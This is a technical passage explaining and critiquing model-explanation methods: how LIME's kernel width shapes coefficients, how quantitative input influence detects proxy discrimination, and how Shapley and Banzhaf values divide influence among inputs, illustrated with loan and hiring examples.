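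This also happens with trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a smooth non-linear model of the wine data, and the coefficient of one input changed sign. Mardaoui and Garreau examined a text in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default width for text is 0.25, not far from where the sign changes. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find this default unsatisfactory in many respects.

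Garreau and von Luxburg also say that every coefficient tends to 0 as the width shrinks, and their plots show this. The ridge penalty in the code probably causes it, because the penalty dominates once almost all the weights are close to zero. It cannot follow from the formula without the penalty, because their result for linear models does not depend on the width.

A coefficient can vanish at ordinary widths in the first version of LIME analysed in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). This version weights samples by their actual distance from the case and draws all values of an input from a single bell curve. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which has equally steep slopes, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared for the same model. The released code differs from this version, so these numbers do not apply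 to it, but they show how much the coefficients can depend on details of the weighting.

### Decision trees and distant boxes

A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds and returns a constant in each of the resulting boxes. Because explanations add up, Garreau and von Luxburg only needed a formula for a single box. Let the model return 1 in a box that fills exactly one cell of LIME's grid, and 0 elsewhere. Let k be the number of inputs on which the case lies outside the box's range, and write w for exp(−1/(2ν²)), the factor by which each changed input reduces a sample's weight. Then

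- βⱼ = wᵏ / (pc)ᵈ⁻¹ if the case lies in the box's range on input j
- βⱼ = −wᵏ⁻¹ / ((p − 1)(pc)ᵈ⁻¹) if it does not

Consider a lender that cuts income and debts into four ranges each and approves only applicants with income in the top range and debts in the lowest. The default width gives these coefficients:

| Applicant | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| top income, lowest debts (approved) | 0.318 | 0.318 |
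| top income, higher debts | 0.227 | −0.106 |
| lower income, lowest debts | −0.106 | 0.227 |
| lower income, higher debts | −0.076 | −0.076 |

The second row covers both applicants whose debts are just above the limit and those with the largest debts, because the distance does not depend on how far a value has moved. For the most indebted applicant, the model returns 0 for every similar profile, yet the income coefficient is 72 per cent of the approved applicant's.

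Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern when they trained a tree on data with a single bump. Two cases far from the bump, but in line with it on the first input, still had a large coefficient for that input. They call this undesirable because an explanation of a flat region should be close to zero. The criticism is strong if the explanation is meant to describe the model near the case, but weaker for a credit refusal, where a top-range income is one of the two conditions for approval and an applicant may want to know that it has been met. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the effect to be less visible with many inputs, because cases then line up with a box less often, and they suggest a distance that uses the actual values.

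### The meaning of "local"

At the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a sample has a weight of 0.51 even if every input falls in a different range from the case's. On average, three quarters of the inputs fall in a different range, so most weights are close to exp(−1/2), or 0.61. With ten inputs, 87 per cent of samples have a weight between 0.55 and 0.67.

Because LIME draws the inputs independently and the weights multiply, weighting the samples has exactly the same effect on the limit as dropping the weights and keeping each input in the case's range with probability 1/(pc) instead of 1/p. With four ranges and ten inputs, that raises the probability from 25 per cent to 26.3 per cent. The narrower width in the package's documentation would raise it to 26.7 per cent, and the default width with fifty inputs gives 25.3 per cent, so the kernel hardly matters in any of these settings.

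Only the comparison between the applicant's own income range and the other income ranges remains local, while debts, age and employment vary over almost the whole dataset.

A much narrower kernel would not solve this by itself. With ten inputs, only about one sample in 260,000 keeps the other nine in the same ranges as the case being explained, so a run of 5,000 samples usually contains none. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which avoid vanishing coefficients and most of the sign changes but also remove most of the explanation's locality.

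### Links to gradients

A model's gradient at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each input. It describes the model's behaviour near a case in the strictest sense of "near", but computing it normally requires access to the model's internals, and the slopes can vary sharply between nearby points. To reduce this variation, SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks, averages the gradients at many random points around the case.

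Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a simplified LIME gives the same result as SmoothGrad in expectation. Their version, C-LIME, draws samples from a bell curve centred on the case and fits an ordinary linear regression to the raw inputs. It has no ranges, weights or penalty. If the inputs are drawn independently with variance σ², both methods return

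cov(aⱼ, f(a)) / σ²

for input j, where a is a random sample and cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The expression is a regression slope. The proof uses Stein's lemma, according to which the covariance of a normally distributed input with a smooth function of it equals the variance times the function's average slope. Someone with only black-box access can thus estimate an average gradient by regression.

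C-LIME's explanations also avoid the jumps that default LIME's have at the edges of ranges. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, moving the case by a distance r changes the explanation by at most G · r / (2σ). A larger σ makes the explanation more stable but averages over a wider region.

The equivalence with SmoothGrad requires a smooth model, although the theorem does not list this as a condition. A decision tree's slope is zero everywhere except at its thresholds, where it is undefined. SmoothGrad therefore returns zero for the tree, although the covariance can be well above zero. The equivalence also does not cover the default LIME for tables. That version draws samples from across the whole dataset, and its coefficients compare ranges of feature values.

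Image LIME is also related to another gradient method, integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference image to the original and multiplies each pixel's average slope by the change in that pixel. The gradient at the original image alone would be a poor guide because it can drop to almost zero when a network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the model with a linear approximation built from these averaged slopes and applied their formula for linear models. Under this approximation, a patch's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, with the greyed-out image as the reference.

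LIME and integrated gradients were compared on 1,000 small images and four networks, using the five patches with the largest positive coefficients under each method. Overlap was measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell to 0.71 for the deepest network. On larger photographs with three well-known networks it was between 0.35 and 0.43, or roughly three patches out of five in common. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. The values of the coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed. Integrated gradients are therefore good evidence of which patches LIME highlights for simple networks, and weaker evidence for the large networks that people want explained. They give no information about a random forest, where they are all zero.

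### Reading a coefficient

For tabular data, a negative coefficient for "low income" means that the model's weighted average output was lower in the samples that kept the low income than in those that changed it. A higher income would not necessarily help this applicant. In the running example, the coefficient is −0.417, but changing income alone leaves the refusal in place. The sign also does not show whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's present level, as the applicants with incomes of 29,000 and 31,000 demonstrate. A sign that stays the same across several kernel widths and several numbers of ranges is more trustworthy than one from a single run with the default settings.

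The ranking of the inputs depends on both how strongly the model responds to each input and how unusual the case's value for that input is. With the linear model above, an applicant in the top income range gets 0.343 for income and one in the third range gets 0.037, although an extra thousand in income changes the model's output by the same amount for both. Income could therefore rank first for one applicant and last for the other. This is a reasonable way to show what sets an applicant apart from others, but it doesn't show that the lender gives more weight to income in one case than in the other.

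A coefficient is in the units of the model's output. The −0.417 means that the weighted approval rate among LIME's artificial samples, not among real applicants, is 41.7 percentage points lower when income stays low. The coefficients correctly predict the average result of changing several ranges at once if the model is a sum of separate effects, but not if inputs interact, as the surrogate's impossible negative output for the refused applicant showed. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg advise readers not to attach much importance to the values, after finding that equal slopes produced coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. Comparing coefficient sizes between two explanations makes sense only if both used the same ranges, width and replacement values.

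## How quantitative input influence measures one input

QII needs no surrogate model. In its basic form, the influence of an input i is the chosen quantity for the real inputs minus the same quantity after a random replacement of i:

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Q is the quantity of interest, X is a random case from the population, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same case with input i replaced by Uᵢ, the value of i in another case drawn independently.

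This replacement, called an intervention, keeps the overall mix of values. If 30 per cent of applicants have a degree, about 30 per cent of the altered cases do too. But having a degree is no longer correlated with the applicant's age, job or address, so a change in Q can only come from the model's use of the degree itself.

### The moving company

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with software that selects applicants for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Men can lift more on average, so gender correlates with both lifting ability and being hired. The software approves 20 per cent of the women. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value does not change that share, but randomising her lifting ability instead raises it by 20 percentage points.

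The example's figures hold exactly if half of the applicants are men, 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women can lift the required weight, and the software hires everyone who can. Then 40 per cent of all applicants can lift it, so replacing each woman's lifting ability with a value drawn at random from all applicants raises the women's approval rate from 20 to 40 per cent. The software hires men at three times the rate of women, but a program that read the gender field could produce the same hiring rates. Changing the gender field would distinguish the two programs, because it would affect only the second one's decisions.

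This calculation still counts a woman as a woman after her gender field is changed to "male", because it groups people by their gender in the original data and changes only the value that the software receives.

### Quantities of interest

The formula covers many questions because Q can be almost any property of the model's outputs. For a classifier c that returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the main versions are:

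- **One person's outcome:** c(x) − P(c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) = 1), the person's actual result minus the chance of approval after the replacement.
- **The probability that the input is pivotal:** P(c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(x)), the chance that the replacement changes the person's result. Averaged over everyone, it measures the input's importance in the whole model.
- **A group's approval rate:** P(c(X) = 1 | X in the group) − P(c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) = 1 | X in the group).
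- **The gap between groups:** G(X) − G(X₋ᵢUᵢ), where G is the absolute difference between the approval rate inside the group and the rate outside it.

With the figures above, the moving company's software gives these results:

| Quantity of interest | Influence of lifting ability | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a woman who cannot lift the weight | −0.40 | 0 |
| Probability of being pivotal for her | 0.40 | 0 |
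| Average probability of being pivotal | 0.48 | 0 |
| Women's approval rate | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.40 | 0 |

A negative influence on an outcome means that the person or group does worse with the input's real value than with a random one. The probability of being pivotal is never negative.

An input's influence also depends on how common the person's value for that input is. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, changed the example so that 90 per cent of the applicants are men and half of all applicants, all of them men, are good lifters. Suppose the software hires only men who are good lifters. For a man it hires, gender has a single-input influence of 0.1 and lifting ability has one of 0.5, although the rule requires both equally. Gender has less influence because a random replacement for "male" is usually "male" again. Merrick and Taly treat this difference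 as an artefact of the data. The difference is misleading if the applicant wants to know the rule, but reasonable if he wants to know what set him apart from the other applicants.

Average QII resembles permutation importance, an older measure that shuffles an input across the dataset and records how much accuracy falls. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) treats both as comparisons between the real data and an altered version. The two measures can disagree. If shuffling an input corrects as many wrong answers as it introduces, the input has no permutation importance, but its average QII may be large.

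### Finding proxies for a protected trait

A proxy is an input associated with a protected trait such as sex or race. Most datasets contain many proxies, and a list of correlations doesn't show which ones the model uses. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model may ignore a possible proxy because it doesn't help to predict the target or because other inputs are more informative. Testing whether a model uses a proxy therefore requires intervening on it. The gap version of QII does this and measures how much of the gap depends on the proxy. In the moving company example, replacing lifting ability closes the entire 40-point gap.

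An input can have a high influence on the gap without being a proxy by itself, although Datta and colleagues call it straightforward that any such input is a proxy. Suppose a model approves people who give different answers to two yes/no questions. All men give the same answer to both questions and all women give different answers, but "yes" and "no" are equally common for each question in both groups. The model approves every woman and no man, and randomizing either answer removes the gap. Neither answer alone helps predict a person's sex, so only the pair is a proxy. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a follow-up to QII, therefore tests intermediate results inside a program as well as its inputs. A result counts as a proxy in use if it is strongly associated with the protected class and its QII on the output is high enough.

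"Proxy" also has a causal meaning. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as something, such as a name, that the protected trait affects and that someone has decided should not affect the prediction. Applying that definition requires a causal diagram of the world, which QII does not need. Neither approach determines which proxies are acceptable. Datta and colleagues give the example of standardized test scores, which universities widely accept even though the scores may be proxies for several protected traits. They describe QII as a diagnostic tool rather than a definition of fairness.

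A model can use a trait even when the gap is zero. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses the term "masked disparity" for cases in which a trait influences the output but is statistically independent of it. For example, an advertiser might show a job advert to men in the east of a city and to women in the west. If both sexes are spread evenly across the city, equal shares of men and women see the advert, so the gap is zero and no input influences it. But replacing a person's sex with a random value changes the result half of the time, so the average version of QII is 0.5. An auditor who computes only the gap version would miss the influence of sex.

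### Classifiers with and without gender

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two datasets. The income data come from the United States census, and the classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The arrest data come from a survey of young people born between 1980 and 1984, and the classifiers predict a history of arrests from age, gender, race, region, drug use and smoking. The team trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and an ensemble of trees on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without. (The paper's text names the ensemble as gradient-boosted trees, while its table of results lists a random forest.)

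For each classifier, they computed the average QII of gender and several measures of association between gender and the output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. The Jaccard index measures how far two groups overlap, and Pearson correlation how closely two variables follow a straight line. The results for logistic regression were:

| Measure | Income, with gender | Income, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
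|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Jaccard index | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.611 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Average QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The 0.036 means that replacing gender with a random value changed the predicted income class of 3.6 per cent of people. The zeros are expected, since a classifier that receives no gender field cannot react to one. Removing gender changed the measures of association only slightly, and some of them rose. The other classifiers gave similar results for these three measures. A fourth measure, group disparity, changed much more but in no consistent direction. On the income data it rose from 0.302 to 0.377 for the decision tree and fell from 0.377 to 0.312 for the support vector machine. An auditor could not tell from these measures alone which classifiers used gender.

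A model's outputs can correlate with a protected trait even when that trait has zero influence. This happened with the classifiers without gender, because other inputs carried much of the same information. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) illustrates this with a clerk who charges non-White borrowers higher interest rates. If race is coded as +1 for White and −1 for non-White applicants, and the clerk subtracts that number from the rate, the average rates differ by 2 points. The clerk ignores ZIP codes, but a linear model trained on these rates without race gives the ZIP code, scaled to unit variance, a weight equal in size to its correlation with race. At a correlation of 0.5, a gap of half a point remains. Race has an influence of 0 in this model, but replacing the ZIP code closes the gap completely.

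### Influence on the gaps

In the income data, marital status had the most influence on people's outcomes and also contributed more than sex to the gap between the sexes. Replacing marital status reduced the gap by 0.09, while replacing sex reduced it by 0.07 and no other input reduced it by more than about 0.02. Replacing "relationship", which records a person's role in the household, widened the gap by 0.09. Datta and colleagues do not explain why. Their chart also reverses the signs of their formula, so it shows marital status with −0.09.

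In the arrest data, by contrast, replacing drug history widened the racial gap by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history made its predictions less unequal. Drug history correlates with race, so a search for correlated inputs would still flag it. Replacing smoking history widened the gap by 0.05, and replacing race itself narrowed it by only 0.01.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the income classifier would be fairer if it did not use the inputs that widen its gap. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which altered the inputs of a classifier that was already trained. A lender that dropped marital status would have to retrain the classifier, and the new one could rely more on other inputs, as the interest-rate model does with the ZIP code.

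They also deliberately introduced discrimination to test whether QII would detect it. They gave everyone a random ZIP code, declared a fraction f of the codes discriminatory, and assigned a negative result to every member of the protected group who lived there. As f rose, the influence of sex on outcomes in the income data grew almost in proportion. The influence of marital status fell, because it could no longer change the result of anyone who was automatically assigned a negative one. This confirms that QII detects direct use of a trait in a case where that use is known. It doesn't test whether QII can detect redlining, in which a lender refuses whole neighbourhoods, because random ZIP codes have no connection with sex and cannot stand in for it.

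These calculations are fast for most models. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples, enough to keep the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent probability. Computing the average QII took about a second for logistic regression or an ensemble of trees, and more than five minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to query. Publishing the influences can reveal information about individuals in the dataset, so the team suggests adding a little random noise. The noise is negligible for most quantities, but for the gap between groups it grows as the group shrinks. It can be too large for groups of about 300 people, the size of the two smallest racial categories in the income data.

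### Refused compared with whom?

Datta and colleagues generalize QII by letting the analyst choose the quantity of interest, the reference distribution that supplies the replacement values, a measure of the difference between the two results, and a way to aggregate effects when inputs change in combination.

Approval rates can be compared by subtraction. If a classifier makes random choices, the quantity can be the whole distribution of outputs, which requires a measure of distance between distributions. Even that can miss the use of an input. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each borderline applicant and approves men on heads and women on tails. The decision on any given toss depends on sex, but every borderline applicant has a 50 per cent chance of approval, so comparing the probabilities does not reveal the use of sex. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes influence on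 the probabilities from influence on the decision for a given toss. The second kind can be detected by treating the coin as another input and holding it fixed.

The reference distribution has the largest effect on explanations of a single decision. In the running example, the lender refused an applicant with a high income and high debts. If the applicant asks "Why was I refused?", the question suggests a comparison with all applicants. A random replacement for debts is "low" half of the time, and low debts would lead to approval, so debts are pivotal with probability 1/2. Suppose the applicant instead asks "Why was I refused and she was not?" about an approved applicant with a high income and low debts. The analyst then uses her values for every replacement, which Datta and colleagues call a constant intervention. Debts are now pivotal with probability 1, and income has no influence because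 both applicants have the same income.

The first answer is smaller because half of the replacements come from people who also have high debts, and comparisons with them don't help explain the refusal. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references to suit the question. To explain why a grading program gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that received an A−. They also examined a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender, which predicted a 28 per cent risk of default for a borrower with a high income. The borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk when the borrower was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the borrower was compared with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

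The reference can also change which input ranks first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. They compared the applicant with two sets of 50 people whom the model only just approved. The first set was chosen at random and also used 53 per cent of their credit on average. Against this set, late payments were by far the leading reason for refusal. The second set contained the people whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. They had all paid late too but used only 27 per cent of their credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant as an extreme case, but the leading reason changed for 32 per cent of all refused applicants. Replacing the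 fitted model with the true risks in the simulation changed it for only about 7 per cent. Both studies used Shapley values to divide the score among inputs, but changing one input at a time also requires choosing a reference.

No calculation can determine which reference to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the purpose and setting of an explanation have to justify the comparisons used to judge it. That seems right for QII too, so a lender that reports an influence should say which applicants it used for comparison.

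An average over many references can also hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained one hourly forecast from a bicycle-rental model. On average, the hour of the day contributed only 3 of the 210 predicted rentals. It was the largest contribution in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with single references, but it was positive in some and negative in others. Effects cannot cancel in this way for one person's yes/no outcome, because a replacement can change that outcome in only one direction. They can cancel for scores and for a group's approval rate, so the analyst should look at the spread as well as the mean.

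### When no single input matters

Single-input QII shares the weakness of every test that changes one input at a time. These are the probabilities that each input is pivotal in the running example, with all applicants as the reference:

| Income | Debts | Output | Income pivotal | Debts pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | approve | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high | high | refuse | 0 | 1/2 |
| low | low | refuse | 1/2 | 0 |
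| low | high | refuse | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all four kinds of applicant, each input is pivotal with probability 1/4, so the measure works for the model as a whole. But it doesn't explain the model's output for the applicant in the last row, and changing the reference doesn't help if the analyst still replaces only one input.

Overlapping inputs may partly explain why more than half of the people in the income data had no influential input either. The data record education twice, as a label such as "11th grade" and as a number, and marital status overlaps with role in the household. When the analyst replaces one input in such a pair, the other still supplies much of the same information, and the classifier may not change its answer. Both inputs can then have an influence of 0 even if the classifier relies heavily on what they record. To detect that reliance, the analyst has to replace both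 inputs together.

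## Joint influence and the Shapley value

Datta and colleagues extend the single-input definition to a set S of inputs:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

The last term is the quantity of interest after the analyst replaces every input in S at once. All the replacement values come from one randomly drawn case, so they are consistent with each other. If the analyst replaces both education columns in the income data, for example, the new label and the new number agree. The replaced inputs lose only their correlation with the unchanged inputs.

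For the applicant with a low income and high debts, Q is the chance of approval. Replacing either input alone leaves Q at 0, but replacing both turns the applicant into a random member of the population, who has a 1/4 chance of approval. The pair therefore has an influence of 0 − 1/4 = −1/4.

This is the total to be divided between the two inputs. The marginal influence of an input i on a set S is the amount it adds when it joins the set:

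ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

Income has a marginal influence of 0 on the empty set and −1/4 on the set that contains debts. The whole −1/4 is attributed to whichever of the two inputs the analyst replaces second, and there is no reason to prefer one order over the other.

### The average over all orders

The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging an input's marginal influence over every order in which the analyst could replace the inputs:

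φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ ι(i, inputs that come before i)

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n inputs. Two inputs have two orders, so income receives (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8, and debts receive the same. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, each value received +1/8 because an output of 1 there corresponds to a refusal here.

The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| Income | Debts | Output | Influence of the pair | Income's share | Debts' share |
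|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | approve | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| high | high | refuse | −1/4 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| low | low | refuse | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| low | high | refuse | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

In the second row, the applicant's high income gets a positive share even though the model refuses the application. Replacing income alone never changes the refusal. But when the analyst replaces the debts, half of the draws lead to approval, and replacing income as well reduces that to a quarter. The high income therefore has a marginal influence of 0 in one order and +1/4 in the other.

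### Why this average and not another?

Game theorists justify the Shapley value by listing properties, called axioms, that a fair division should have and proving that no other division has them all. Datta and colleagues interpret the axioms for input influence:

- **Symmetry.** Two inputs that add the same amount to every set of the others receive equal shares. Income and debts do so for the applicant in the last row.
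- **Dummy.** An input that never adds anything receives 0. If the application form also asked for a favourite colour and the model ignored it, its share would be 0.
- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the influence of all inputs together. Here that is the applicant's outcome minus the general approval rate, or 0 − 1/4.
- **Additivity.** If one adds two influence functions together, each input's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

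Shapley proved in 1953 that his value is the only one with these four properties. Datta and colleagues find additivity hard to justify, because it would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by that constant. They rely instead on Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if an input's marginal influence for every set is at least as high in one setting as in another, its share must be at least as high in the first setting.

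A second lender that looks only at income illustrates this. For the applicant with a low income and high debts, replacing income adds −1/2 whether or not the analyst has already replaced the debts, compared with 0 or −1/4 at the first lender. Income counts more heavily against the applicant at the second lender in both cases, so its Shapley value is −1/2 instead of −1/8.

Young's axioms lead to the same Shapley value formula, so the shares still double when the quantity of interest doubles. This scaling is reasonable, since someone who states approval rates in percentage points instead of fractions would expect every influence to be a hundred times larger. Additivity is also useful in practice, because the Shapley values for the average of several models' scores are the averages of the values for each model.

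If a lender approves only one applicant in a hundred, efficiency requires the shares of any refused applicant to add up to −0.01. Datta and colleagues consider this natural, because a random replacement would rarely have changed the result. But the applicant may find it odd that a very strict lender's inputs all appear to have had almost no influence.

### What the Banzhaf value changes

The Banzhaf value, which like the Shapley value has a history in the measurement of voting power, gives every set of the other inputs equal weight:

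βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ ι(i, S), summed over all sets S without i

The Shapley value gives every set *size* equal weight. The two formulas agree when there are two inputs. Suppose the lender adds a third condition, a permanent job, which half of all applicants meet independently of the others. It now approves one applicant in eight. For someone who fails all three conditions, only replacing all three inputs has any effect, and the total is −1/8. The Shapley value gives each input a third of that, or −1/24. The Banzhaf value gives each −1/32, because only one of the four sets of other inputs produces an effect. The Banzhaf shares add up to −3/32, which is three quarters of the total. With ten such conditions, they would add up to only 2 per cent of it.

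The Banzhaf value, however, handles merged inputs more consistently. If the lender combines debts and job into a single field, the new field's Banzhaf value is −1/16, which is the sum of the two original fields' Banzhaf values. The new field's Shapley value is also −1/16, but the original fields' Shapley values sum to −1/12. A lender can therefore change an explanation based on Shapley values by splitting one field into two, without changing any decision.

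Most sets contain about half of the inputs, so the Banzhaf value depends mainly on medium-sized sets. Datta and colleagues recommend it where large sets are likely to matter, and the Shapley value where small sets may matter too. They add that neither value accounts for which interventions are possible or desirable. If an analyst can change only a few inputs at a time, averaging over small sets alone would be reasonable.

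Datta and colleagues also discuss the Deegan-Packel index, which considers only minimal sets that change a yes/no result and divides the credit equally within each. They link it to a theory of causal responsibility. If eleven voters all choose the same candidate, six must switch to change the result, and the theory gives each voter a responsibility of 1/6. Datta and colleagues mistakenly calculate the same figure for the index. The credit for each minimal set adds up to 1, so eleven interchangeable voters must receive 1/11 each.

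### The cost of an estimate

The income data have 13 inputs, which have about 6.2 billion possible orders. An analyst estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of them:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs and a random case from the dataset.
2. Starting from the applicant's own values, replace the inputs one by one in that order with the values of the drawn case, and run the model after each replacement.
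3. Credit each input with the output before its replacement minus the output after it.
4. Repeat and average.

For the applicant with a low income and high debts, a quarter of the drawn cases have a high income and low debts. Each of these gives −1 to whichever input comes second in the order, so both averages approach −1/8.

Datta and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples each estimate needs. For samples between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n samples is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). By this bound, an estimate needs about 18,450 samples for an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. The paper's figure of 37,000 comes from a looser form of the bound, 2·exp(−nε²).

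Shapley values need the extra samples, and even those are not quite enough. A single draw can credit an input with −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide as the bound assumes, which quadruples the number of samples required to about 74,000. With 37,000, the guaranteed error is 0.014. The typical error is smaller because the inequality covers the worst case, but the margin matters for the strict lender above, where all the shares add up to −0.01.

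Computing one person's report on an ordinary computer took 6.9 seconds for logistic regression, 7.8 for a decision tree and 9.3 for an ensemble of trees. It took 2,522 seconds, or 42 minutes, for a kernel support vector machine. Computing Banzhaf values took about as long.

### Two personal reports

Datta and colleagues computed Shapley values for people whose predictions were surprising. One of them, "Mr. X", is a 23-year-old, unmarried repair worker from Vietnam who left school in the 11th grade. The classifier predicted that he had a low income, although he had reported capital gains of more than $14,000. In the data, only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income. Mr. X might therefore suspect that the prediction was due to his ethnicity or country of origin. According to his Shapley values, his marital status, role in the household and education contributed most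 to the low prediction, while his capital gains counted most in his favour.

A classifier trained on the arrest data predicted an arrest history for "Mr. Z", even though he had never used drugs or smoked. His report showed that race, year of birth and gender had the most influence on that prediction. Mr. Z is Black, and because the analyst replaced race independently of the inputs left in place, its influence shows that the classifier used race directly.

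Mr. X's report is weaker evidence that ethnicity played no part. It describes how the classifier used the race and country fields in his case, but marital status and role in the household could still carry information about his race or country.

### Protecting the people in the dataset

Datta and colleagues add random noise to published influences to make them differentially private, meaning that changing any one person's record hardly alters the probability of any published result. The noise must be scaled to the largest change that one record could cause. For an individual's outcome, this change is one divided by the number of records, or about 0.00003 in the income data.

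The noise can be much larger for the gap between two groups, since one person among 311 can change the group's approval rate by 0.003, and hiding that person requires noise of a similar size. By comparison, most inputs in the income data change the gap between the sexes by 0.02 or less. Datta and colleagues regard a result as useless if the noise exceeds 0.005. They report that this happened 8 per cent of the time for the group of 311 and 13 per cent for a group of 271, but their own formula gives about 46 per cent for the group of 311.

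### An alternative that uses only the data

Yair Zick, who co-developed QII, later helped develop a competing measure. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019) object that QII needs a lot of computation and has to query the model on cases that are not in the dataset. Some of these cases make no sense. For example, a medical classifier might have to assess pregnant men.

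Their measure uses only existing cases and the model's results for them. For a case x, it adds up the differences between x and every other case y:

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) · α(distance between x and y) · s

Here s is +1 if the model gives x and y the same result and −1 if it doesn't, and α is a weight the analyst chooses. A positive number for an input means that a higher value makes the current result more likely among similar cases.

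Sliwinski and colleagues prove that only measures of this form satisfy six axioms. Shifting all the data or reversing all the results must not change the influences, and rotating the data must rotate them in the same way. The influences must vary continuously with the data, and their expected value must be zero if the results are random. The most distinctive axiom is a version of monotonicity. If someone argues that a bank refused a loan because the applicant was old, the argument should become stronger if the bank also refused older people and weaker if it approved them.

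The measure fails on the running example, even though these axioms sound reasonable. Let 1 stand for a high income or low debts, and 0 for the opposite, so the refused applicant is (0, 0). The model also refuses (1, 0) and (0, 1), and approves only (1, 1). In their experiments, Sliwinski and colleagues use a weight of one divided by the squared distance, which here gives each input 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. By definition, the positive result for income means that a higher income would make refusal more likely, but a higher income never leads this lender to refuse anyone. The result is positive because the nearest applicants with a higher income still have high debts, so the model refuses them too.

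The rotation axiom also suits features that share a scale, such as pixel brightness, better than features that don't. A mixture of income and age has no clear meaning, and the distances change if the analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. This change doesn't affect QII because QII only replaces values.

In the longer version of their paper, Sliwinski and colleagues concede that methods with black-box access give better explanations where data are sparse. They tested their measure on 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces. It plausibly explained one happy face by the bright mouth and its dark corners, but neither it nor the two methods compared with it could explain a tilted face, which had few similar examples in the data. They also write that no set of axioms is universally correct. This also applies to the Shapley value, whose uniqueness is only as persuasive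 as the axioms behind it. Their measure is most useful to someone who has a lender's past decisions but cannot query the lender's model.

### Can an irrelevant input rank first?

A more radical objection comes from researchers who explain models with formal logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) look for sets of inputs that guarantee an output and contain no unnecessary inputs. If the inputs in such a set keep their values, the output stays the same whatever happens to the others. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise.

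For the applicant with a high income and high debts, high debts alone guarantee refusal. Income is therefore irrelevant by this definition, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

In Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, a model has four yes/no inputs and returns 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 0 and so is the output. The last three zeros guarantee that output whatever the first input is, so the first input is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 0.172, while each of the other three gets −0.120. They criticize SHAP, a popular tool that approximates Shapley values, but QII gives the same numbers here if all combinations of inputs are equally common.

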